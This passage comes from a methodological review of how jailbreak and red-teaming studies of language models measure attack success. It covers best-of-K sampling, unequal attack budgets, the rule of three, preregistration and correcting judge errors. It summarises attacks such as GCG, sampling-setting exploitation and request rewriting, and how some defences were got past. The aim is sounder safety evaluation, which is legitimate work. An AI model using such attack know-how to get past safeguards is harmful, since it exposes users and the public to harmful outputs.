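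Readers can't always calculate the rate they want from published figures. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so this is a best-of-5 rate. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones.

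The best-of-K formula applies to each goal separately because goals differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack has an average one-shot success rate of 20% across five goals. Its best-of-49 rate is also 20% if it always succeeds on one goal and never on the others, but almost 100% if it succeeds 20% of the time on every goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many prompts were less likely to succeed, but fewer had almost no chance of succeeding.

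Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to model how the probability of success varies between goals. They show that when the number of attempts per goal, K, is large, the share of goals that remain unbroken shrinks in proportion to K⁻ᵃ, where a is one of the curve's two parameters and is small when many goals have a success probability near zero. If a is 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of only about 2.5. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Each fitted curve holds only for one combination of attack, target, judge and set of goals.

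### Comparing attacks and systems

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack, Generation Exploitation, had an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for an established attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how Huang's team had obtained each figure.

Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings with eight responses each, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge. For GCG, they refined a string of text over 500 steps to add to each request, but took only one response at the end. So Generation Exploitation's success rate of 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 0.31 is a one-shot rate. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success,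 at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time.

The ranking might even reverse in a comparison on equal terms. In the experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the one-shot rate for unmodified requests was about 20%, below GCG's 31%, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a more even comparison would credit GCG with a success if any of 392 of the 500 strings it produced along the way worked. A p-value plot wouldn't expose this mismatch, because each rate can be a correct estimate of a different quantity.

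Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one does better can depend on that number. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model. An attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than its rival with one attempt per goal but better with 15. Nguyen and colleagues also found a reversal, on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, against 32% for one that hides the request in a story. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per goal, the rates were 16% and 66%. They had also reduced the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole change. Researchers could avoid declaring a winner at an arbitrary number of attempts by publishing each attack's success rate for a range of numbers.

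Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 studies and ran 20 attacks on 11 models. They found that a low ASR can mean a model failed to carry out a disguised request, not that it recognised the request and refused. This complicates comparisons between systems, because a model that can't decode a cipher will look safe against attacks that use one, and it could lose that protection when its developer makes it more capable.

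### The repeated-sampling baseline

To show that a jailbreak helps an attacker, researchers need to know what the attacker could achieve without it. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models and counted a goal as broken if any of about 50 attempts succeeded. They also tested the unmodified goal prompts, but only once each. On Llama 2 7B, the unmodified prompts scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak scored 0.88.

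Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified prompts the same advantage by sampling 50 responses to each of the same 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. They got an ASR of 0.83, while most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6 on this model. If the figures are comparable, an attacker could do better by sending the unmodified prompt 50 times than by using most of the published techniques.

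But the judges differed, which may matter more than Chouldechova and colleagues expected. They used a classifier that Huang and colleagues had released. In a similar experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used a classifier from the same work to judge 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unmodified requests, sampled at the more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The ASR was 80% when the classifier judged the responses, close to the 0.83, but 50% when a language model with stricter instructions judged them and about 42% when one author read them informally. Some responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The 0.83 may therefore be well above the share of goals for which the model gave a useful harmful answer.

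Repeated sampling is still a serious baseline. With one response per request, the same model had scored 0% with both the classifier and the stricter judge. A paper that gives its jailbreak K attempts should also give the unmodified prompts K attempts, with the same settings and judge.

### Goal prompts that break no policy

Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 prompts to violate 16 categories of rules in major AI companies' usage policies, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that a model could answer many of them without violating any reasonable reading of those policies. For example, one prompt in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps. In some categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the prompts without a jailbreak, probably more because the prompts allowed acceptable answers than because the models were unsafe.

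Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks on political topics succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the study's ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the prompts ask whether the model can do something, such as write campaign emails, without asking it to do so. If most of the requests were permissible, the high success rate is weak evidence that the ban failed.

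Unsuitable prompts also spoil comparisons between topics. The ASR may be higher for adult content than for crime only because the crime prompts were harder, since researchers rarely try to match difficulty across categories. The equivalent mistake in a heart attack study would be to count patients who had only indigestion. Epidemiologists' risk-of-bias checklists can cover this sort of error, and an assessor could look for it in a jailbreak study with only the prompts and the policy.

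### What a clean result can establish

When a developer reports that none of 520 attacks worked, readers may conclude that a break is unlikely. In the 1990s, surgeons' reports of series of operations without a death or complication could lead readers to a similar conclusion. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of a simple formula, now known as the rule of three.

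If the true rate of harm is p, the probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

upper 95% limit ≈ 3/n

The approximation is good when n is above 30. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a run with no successful attacks puts the upper limit at about 0.57%, or one in 174. A service that received a million similar requests could still give about 5,700 harmful answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also says that large-scale use can make improbable outputs eventually certain.

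The upper limit is not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that people who use such limits in later calculations to be cautious may get worse answers than they would by using everything they already knew. For a new AI model, that knowledge might include how often the previous version failed the same test.

Kaur's likelihood ratio gives another way to weigh a clean result. Suppose a developer says that a new safeguard has halved the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.05%, and then gets 520 clean results. The probability of this outcome is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so the ratio is:

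(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

After this test, a reader who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

The 0.77 belongs to this pair of rates and not to AdvBench in general. If the competing rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run gives a ratio of 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. Kaur calculates how many prompts a tester would need at different rates:

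| True rate of harmful answers | Prompts needed for a less than 5% chance of missing it entirely | Prompts needed for a clean run to shift the odds tenfold towards a rate half as high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test collections in Kaur's analysis has 2,100 prompts. Collections of this size can provide good evidence about harms that occur once in 100 requests, but very little about harms that occur once in 10,000. Kaur argues that for the rarest and most serious harms, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

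Kaur also says, correctly, that when harm is fairly common, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is easy to misread, because both results are evidence of a lower rate. At a rate of 1%, a tester would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one is evidence that the true rate is below 1%, and finding none is stronger evidence of that.

### Discrimination and success

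*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the safety of medical treatments, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how many patients it followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients. Thoroughness matters in red-teaming too, because a weak attack will fail against almost any model.

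It might seem to follow that testers should simply use the attack with the highest success rate. Kaur shows why this is wrong. Call the probability that an attack succeeds on a dangerous model q₁, and the probability that it succeeds on an acceptably safe one q₀. After n independent failures, the likelihood ratio is:

((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of attempts against dangerous models and 10% of attempts against safe ones. One failure then gives a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one to nine in favour of safety. With the rates of 0.1% and 0.05% above, a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. If the attack instead succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, the ratio is 1 and a failure provides no evidence. If it succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 85% against safe ones, five failures in a row are slightly weaker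 evidence of safety than one failure of the first attack. Kaur made up these numbers as illustrations, but the same logic applies to a medical test, which is of little use if it comes back positive for nearly everybody.

A published ASR usually measures how often an attack works on a particular model, and doesn't give both rates that this calculation needs. To estimate q₁, a developer could run the attack on a model known to be dangerous. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Estimating q₀ is harder, because the developer needs a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

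### Independent trials

The best-of-K formula, the rule of three and the likelihood ratios all require independent trials, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Trials often aren't independent, because the people who write test prompts produce many versions of a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. If no attack succeeded, the upper limit would then be roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for a proper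 interval.

Attackers who adjust each attempt in response to the last one violate the assumption more seriously. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the model's previous reply, Kaur counts all 100 as one trial. A second trial would need a different person, or at least a fresh start with no shared information. Five experts who work separately and all fail have therefore completed only five trials, even if they sent thousands of prompts. Five trials are too few for the rule of three, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 45% on the next expert's chance of breaking the model.

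## Whether choosing attacks is like choosing an analysis

According to premise 2, choosing attacks and tuning prompts resembles analytic flexibility. Researchers make many choices in a jailbreak study, but reporting the best result misleads readers for only some of those choices.

### A search-space count for a jailbreak study

Young and Kindzierski multiplied the options in each heart attack study, and the same can be done for an invented jailbreak study:

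| Choice | Options | Could a real attacker make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 5 | Usually not |
| Set of goal prompts | 4 | No |
| Judge | 3 | No |
| Attack template | 6 | Yes |
| Temperature | 5 | Yes, if the service lets users set it |
| Attempts allowed per goal | 4 | Yes, up to the attacker's budget |

search space = 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 7,200

The options are realistic. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes red-teaming software that lets the user separately choose a category of harm, an attack technique and a way of judging success for each run, and add new ones as plugins. With such a tool, a team could run much of the grid of combinations overnight.

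The 7,200 combinations come from two kinds of choice. The analyst and a real attacker both choose the template, the temperature and the number of attempts, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 combinations. Only the analyst chooses the target, the prompt set and the judge, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60.

### The attacker's choices and the analyst's

Somebody who wants a harmful answer will try several templates and keep going after a refusal, so a test that forbade trying the 120 combinations and keeping the best would underestimate the danger. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* therefore gives its red team everything a novice attacker could use, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies which attack from a fixed library a tester should try next when attempts are limited.

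Choosing a judge is different from choosing an attack, because an attacker gains nothing when a keyword rule counts a useless answer as a success. The prompt set is also the analyst's choice, since an attacker already has a request in mind. If researchers try an attack on four prompt sets and publish only the highest success rate, they are reporting selectively in the same sense as in epidemiology, because they have found the easiest prompts and presented the result as a property of the attack.

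How much selection is acceptable depends on the attacker. Someone who wants a set of instructions and doesn't care which chatbot provides them can choose among all five targets. The best of the five results is therefore the right one to report, though it describes the five as a group. The red team in the example safety case may even pick the easiest requests, which makes the test deliberately hard on the developer.

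The number of attempts is partly the attacker's choice and partly the analyst's. An attacker will use as many attempts as the budget allows, because the best-of-K rate never falls as K increases, but a researcher decides which K to report. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents over several turns of conversation, largely removes that decision. It caps the number of strategies and the turns per strategy, then records how much of this budget the attacker used before the first jailbreak. The method is survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. The resulting curve gives the success rate at any budget up to the cap.

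### The same algebra with a different meaning

The chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests of effects that don't exist, each at the 5% significance level, is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. The best-of-K rate for a single goal is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If p is 5%, the formulas are identical, and 60 tests or 60 attempts give about 95%.

The 95% is the chance that the researchers have something false to publish in the first case, and the chance that an attacker gets a harmful answer in the second. Earlier refusals don't make that answer less harmful. The researchers can also send the same prompt to the same model again within seconds. If it succeeds on about five of the next 100 attempts, they have confirmed the break and estimated how often it happens. Somebody would need new patients to check a significant result from the Boston heart attack study.

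However, the best-of-K formula also applies to the judge's false positives. Beyer and colleagues warn that every additional query gives an attack another chance to benefit from a judge's error. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes. If an attack makes 60 attempts at a goal and the model never gives a harmful answer, the judge will still record at least one success 45% of the time. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers read the apparent successes themselves, especially when an attack makes many attempts.

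### What the search does to each claim

How widely researchers searched hardly matters if they claim only that a break exists. They can pick the weakest of five targets and the easiest of 400 requests, as long as they name both and somebody confirms that the answer is harmful. But picking the most lenient judge could invalidate the claim, because that judge may count a harmless answer as a break.

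If a success rate comes from searching the attacker's 120 combinations, its definition needs to include that search. "An attacker who tries all 120 succeeds on 70% of these goals" and "this template succeeds on 70% of these goals" are different claims, and either could be true. Searching the analyst's 60 combinations has no such interpretation, because no attacker achieves the rate that results from choosing the most favourable prompt set and judge.

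A team comparing two attacks needs to try as many combinations for one as for the other. If it tries 120 for its own attack and only one for a rival's, the difference in success rates partly reflects the unequal effort.

A broader attack search that finds no break strengthens the claim that a break is unlikely, rather than weakening it. A developer who finds nothing after trying all 120 combinations has learned more than one who tried a single template at one temperature. Young and Kindzierski treat a large search space as a reason to distrust a study, so by their count the more thorough test would be less trustworthy. The analyst's choices can still make a clean result misleading, however many templates the red team tried. This would happen if the safeguard failed on one of four prompt sets and the developer published only the other three.

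### Prompts tuned on the requests they are scored on

Choosing an attack is harder to distinguish from choosing an analysis when researchers revise a template until it works well on 100 goal prompts and then report its success rate on the same 100. Attackers can choose their template, so the search is legitimate, but the chosen template's score is partly due to luck.

Suppose all 120 combinations have the same true success rate of 20%, and a team tries each on 100 goals. If the results vary independently, the scores will have a standard deviation of four percentage points, and the best of the 120 will score about 30%. On a new set of goals, that combination will score about 20%. Machine-learning researchers avoid this problem by tuning on one set of examples and testing on another.

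The 36 jailbreak settings that Maple and colleagues tried show that luck isn't always the main issue. If every setting had truly succeeded at the average rate of 16%, the luckiest would have scored about 24% on 100 goals. The best scored 81%, so nearly all of the gap between it and the average reflects a real difference between the settings, at least on those goals and with that judge.

Whether it is a mistake to tune and test an attack on the same goals depends on how people will use the attack. GCG, for example, can optimise a new string of text for each goal. A real attacker would tune it on the request that matters to them, so researchers can do the same, provided they count the tuning in the attack's budget. But people will apply a reusable template to requests that its inventors never tried, so researchers should measure its success rate on goals they didn't use to develop it.

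### Selection in two directions

Critics of air pollution research mostly worry that researchers favour positive results. In jailbreak research, which result is favourable depends on what the paper proposes. A paper that introduces an attack benefits when that attack succeeds often and rival attacks succeed rarely. A paper that introduces a defence benefits when attacks succeed rarely on the defended model and often on the undefended one, because it reports the difference as the defence's effect.

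Beyer and colleagues give examples of uneven treatment. Most papers report an attack at a single level of effort, typically the one that gives the highest success rate with the resources available. When researchers use GCG as a baseline, they usually leave it at its default settings, which run many steps and make it seem to need a lot of compute. Beyer and colleagues found that it can reach substantial success rates with far fewer steps. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that standard prompt sets and judges don't solve this problem, because many evaluations keep each attack's original search settings and so give the attacks different budgets. In an extreme case, Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, with 392 responses per goal, to GCG with one.

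Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a defence that trains a model to resist the GCG attack. Like many attacks, GCG is designed to make the model begin its answer with a fixed phrase of agreement. R2D2 holds up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the same phrase, but it remains vulnerable to one in which a second model rewrites the request. A paper that tested R2D2 only against attacks that aim for that phrase could accurately report a low success rate and still give a false impression of safety. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes stronger attacks that got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

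These examples show that researchers have treated attacks unequally, but not how much this changes published rates in general. To test this directly, somebody could compare each attack's success rate in the paper that introduced it with its rate in later papers that used it as a baseline, keeping only the pairs with the same target, prompts, judge and budget. If authors favour their own methods, the original rates should be higher. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of this kind.

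It would also be difficult to carry out, because two groups rarely publish the same measurement. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 AI benchmarks. A single party reported the results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark combinations. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. The collection covers AI benchmarks in general, and a difference between two scores doesn't show whether either organisation was favouring its own product.

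Epidemiologists' tools would also be less reliable if results were selected in both directions. A funnel plot, for example, is used to detect results missing from one side. If attack papers leave out low success rates and defence papers leave out high ones, the combined results could look balanced even though both groups reported selectively.

### LLM hacking

The closest measured parallel comes from social science, where researchers increasingly use language models to label large collections of text. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025) studied how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They call this LLM hacking, by analogy with p-hacking.

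Baumann and colleagues assembled 37 labelling tasks that already had reliable labels, mostly from people. In one, the labeller decides whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the same texts, with five to seven versions of the prompt for each task, and produced 13 million labels. Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the existing labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a combination as wrong if its result differed from the result with the existing labels, either in whether there was a significant difference or in the direction of that difference.

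A researcher determined to get a particular answer could nearly always find a combination that gave it:

| Wrong conclusion | Share of hypotheses for which at least one combination produced it |
|---|---|
| A significant difference where the existing labels showed none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where the existing labels showed one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

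Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced the first two figures only to 69.7% and 68.1%.

Honest researchers were also at risk, because the error rate averaged over the combinations was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. The best models in the study were from the GPT-4o generation, so current ones may do better, although the gains from larger models were already shrinking. A researcher who commits to one combination in advance has the same chance of being wrong as one who picks it at random, so preregistration can stop researchers from choosing a convenient instrument but doesn't make the one they choose more accurate.

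In these studies, the language model is a measuring instrument. Rewording its prompt changes the labels it gives the manifestos but not the manifestos themselves. In a jailbreak study, the judge is the instrument, and LLM hacking applies to it directly because a team could reword the judge's instructions until the success rate looked right. But the target model is what the researchers are studying. Rewording an attack prompt changes what the target does, and they want to measure that change.

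In *Prompt-Hacking*, an opinion paper about using language models to analyse data, Kosch and Feger (2025) coin the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", and condemn the practice as a threat to research integrity. The analogy can mislead here, because adjusting the prompt to reach a known outcome is the whole task for somebody inventing a jailbreak. Their complaint that researchers don't report how many prompts failed does apply to jailbreak reports, because readers need that number to work out how many prompts the attacker tried.

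### What a red team can register in advance

A team can't preregister an attack that hasn't been invented yet, but it can preregister the rest of the test: the target's version, the goal prompts, the judge and its instructions, the budget and the stopping rule.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests filters that screen a model's conversations for harmful content, shows that a team can specify the queries and the criteria for success while leaving the choice of attack open. Its human red-teamers got eight harmful queries and could use any technique to look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on all eight. A response counts as successful if it scores at least half as high as the response of a model without safeguards. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the queries.

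When the researchers in the same study added up the red team's queries, they included only users whose queries the filter had refused more than 5% of the time, because some people might have been using their access for other purposes. This choice is reasonable but easy to overlook, and a different cut-off would change the number of queries and therefore the apparent effort needed to find a jailbreak. A team that registered the cut-off beforehand could show that it hadn't chosen one to make its results look better.

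Registering the budget is harder with human attackers, since nobody knows in advance how much they will work. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the researchers invited 405 people and estimated that 183 took an active part and that the total effort was 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). A team running a programme like this could register its length and the method for estimating hours, then report the estimate with its uncertainty.

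Without a stopping rule, a developer can end the test after two weeks with few or no successful attacks, and an attack's inventor can keep adding goal prompts until the success rate passes a round number. The example safety case has a stopping rule for individual requests. Red-teamers know before they begin that they will move to a new request when their score is high enough. If the whole test had a similar rule, readers would know that the result didn't determine when the test ended.

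For the 60 combinations that only the analyst controls, a simpler remedy is to register all 60 and publish every success rate, if the team has the resources to run them all. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every registered configuration in studies that use models to label data. This is a multiverse analysis with the list fixed beforehand, which answers Thomas and colleagues' objection that researchers can also be selective about which robustness checks they run.

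### PREP-Eval

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a general procedure for preregistering AI evaluations. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators submit a time-stamped plan at the end of the third phase. They may change their methods later, as long as they explain what they changed and why in a final report at the end of the sixth.

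One of the worked examples is a 2023 red-teaming study of GPT-3 in which Casper and colleagues looked for prompts that would make the model produce obviously false statements. They had people label 20,000 sentences, trained a classifier on the labels, and used the classifier to train a second model to write the prompts. In the plan that Carro and colleagues reconstruct, the goal is to raise the share of false statements from the usual 30% to above 70%, and the final test uses 100 generated prompts. The plan specifies how the team will search but not which prompts it will find, so it could have been registered before the attack existed.

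The result was 74%, which Carro and colleagues count as meeting the numerical target, though they note that the original paper gave no confidence interval. If each of the 100 prompts counts once, the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 82%, so the true rate could be below the target. The team also wanted a diverse set of prompts but had no measure of diversity, and the prompts turned out to be mostly about a few political subjects. Writing a plan first would probably have exposed both gaps. But Carro and colleagues wrote this plan from a finished paper, so the example shows that the form fits a red-teaming study but doesn't show whether using it improves the results.

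They also say the procedure poorly suits purely exploratory work or very short deadlines. That excludes a lot of red teaming, in which people look for weaknesses that nobody has thought of. A team can explore first and register a plan only when it wants to publish a percentage.

### Preregistering for the next model

In most sciences, preregistration works because the data don't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues point out that this safeguard fails for a language model that is already available, since a researcher can run the study privately, adjust it until it works and then register the plan. They propose registering the complete procedure along with a rule for which future models qualify, then running the real test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. In their data, the median wait for such a model was about ten days.

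Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models had to say whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. People presumably wrote all of them, because chatbots weren't widely available yet. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. They should choose the later day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

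In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 (73%) in the diary task. Following their own advice, Thomas and colleagues also preregistered the experiment in March 2026. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the last model before registration, six failed on the first qualifying model released afterward.

The diary result is weaker than it looks because the 53% threshold is very low. A model that answered at random would choose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues set the threshold low on purpose, to detect small shifts, and say that a conventional significance test would require 59%. In their published results, 44 of the 184 valid runs of the diary task (24%) reached 53%. So even if the configurations had no lasting effect, we would expect about 76% of the hacks to fail on the next model, which is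 almost the same as the observed 73%.

The review task gives some evidence of lasting effects. Only 12% of all runs reached the 3% bar, but 26% of the hacks (just six cases) carried over to the next model. In the diary task, the protocol may work mainly because it requires a second measurement. A rerun on the same model with new diaries might have removed as many hacks.

This protocol needs little change for a judge. A team could register the judge's instructions and use the next suitable model to apply them. An attack may fail on the next model even if it worked exactly as reported, because the developer may have trained the new model to resist it. The next model is therefore a fair test of a claim that an attack works on language models in general, but not of a claim that it worked on one particular target. To check the narrower claim, the team could register its best template and run it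 once on goal prompts not used in tuning, while the original version of the target is still available.

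## Errors by the judge, and tests where the true answer is known

A team that registers its judge in advance can no longer pick the most lenient one, but the judge will still make mistakes. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for errors in diagnostic tests, which miss some infected people and give positive results for some healthy ones. The same algebra works for attack success rates.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

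Suppose an attack gets one response for each goal prompt. Three quantities determine the rate that the researchers will report:

- α is the true success rate, the share of responses that really are harmful.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the probability that the judge counts a harmful response as a success. Epidemiologists call it sensitivity.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the probability that the judge counts a harmless response as a success. Epidemiologists usually give its complement, specificity, which is 1 − FPR.

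Harmful responses contribute TPR·α to the reported rate and harmless ones contribute FPR·(1 − α), so on average:

expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Solving this for α gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and the reported rate is 30%, the corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 25%.

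The correction matters most when the reported rate is low. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. A red team that reports a 5% success rate on a well-defended model has much the same problem, because a few false positives could account for most of the reported successes.

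Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose the same formula for language models used as judges. They estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of responses labelled by people and put the estimates into the formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, explain that the formula requires, among other conditions, that the labelled sample be independent of the responses in the main test and that TPR differ from FPR.

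The second condition matters because a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often provides no information about α. When TPR − FPR is 0.1, the formula multiplies the sampling error in the reported rate by ten. The formula can also give a negative success rate, as it does when the reported rate is 4% and the estimated FPR is 5%. This could be due to chance, or the labelled sample may not resemble the responses in the test.

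### Equal systems with unequal scores

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. One system nevertheless has an expected ASR of 0.46 and the other 0.60. Only one pair of error rates fits each set of figures:

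| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge is more likely to label B's responses harmful, whether or not they are. Its overall accuracy on each system would not show this, because fewer false negatives on B offset the additional false positives.

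In practice, judges' error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and co-authors in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, an error that was rare on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave the attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the order reversed, with 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

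Correcting each system's rate with its own error rates gives 0.50 for both A and B. But human labels are expensive, so a team may measure the judge's errors on only one system and reuse them for the other. If the team applies B's error rates to A, A's corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 0.27. The gap between these two equally safe systems is then 23 percentage points, up from 14 before correction.

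This shortcut can also widen a gap that is already in the wrong direction, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting the scores with error rates shared by both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

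The best method in Fiedler's comparison starts with the share of correct answers in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers only to adjust that figure. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 15 points, with an interval that still missed the true value. Fiedler advises researchers to report TPR − FPR separately for every model they compare, and to weaken their claims when this difference is low or varies between models.

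### False successes over many attempts

A judge's false positives add up over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the 45% chance of a false success in 60 attempts becomes, in 100 attempts:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Repeated attempts therefore do create a multiple-testing problem, but it lies in the judging and not in the attack.

The correction for a best-of-100 rate has to use error rates for whole goals. Suppose the judge never misses a goal that the attack really broke, but records a false success on 63.4% of the others. A reported rate of 80% then corrects to:

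(0.80 − 0.634) ÷ (1 − 0.634) ≈ 45%

Statisticians who run many tests require stronger evidence from each one. To keep the chance of a false success over 100 attempts at 5%, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per response. By the rule of three, a team would have to check roughly 6,000 harmless responses without finding an error to show that its judge met that rate. Reading the flagged responses, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, is much less work, since confirming one per goal is enough.

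The 63% is a worst case for a judge with an average error rate of 1%. A judge that misclassifies one response to a request will probably misclassify similar ones, so its errors will cluster on particular goals. In the extreme case, it is always wrong on 1% of goals and never on the rest, so only 1% of goals produce a false success, however many attempts the attack makes. A team that knows only the average error rate can't tell where between 1% and 63% its false success rate falls.

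### An audit of flagged responses

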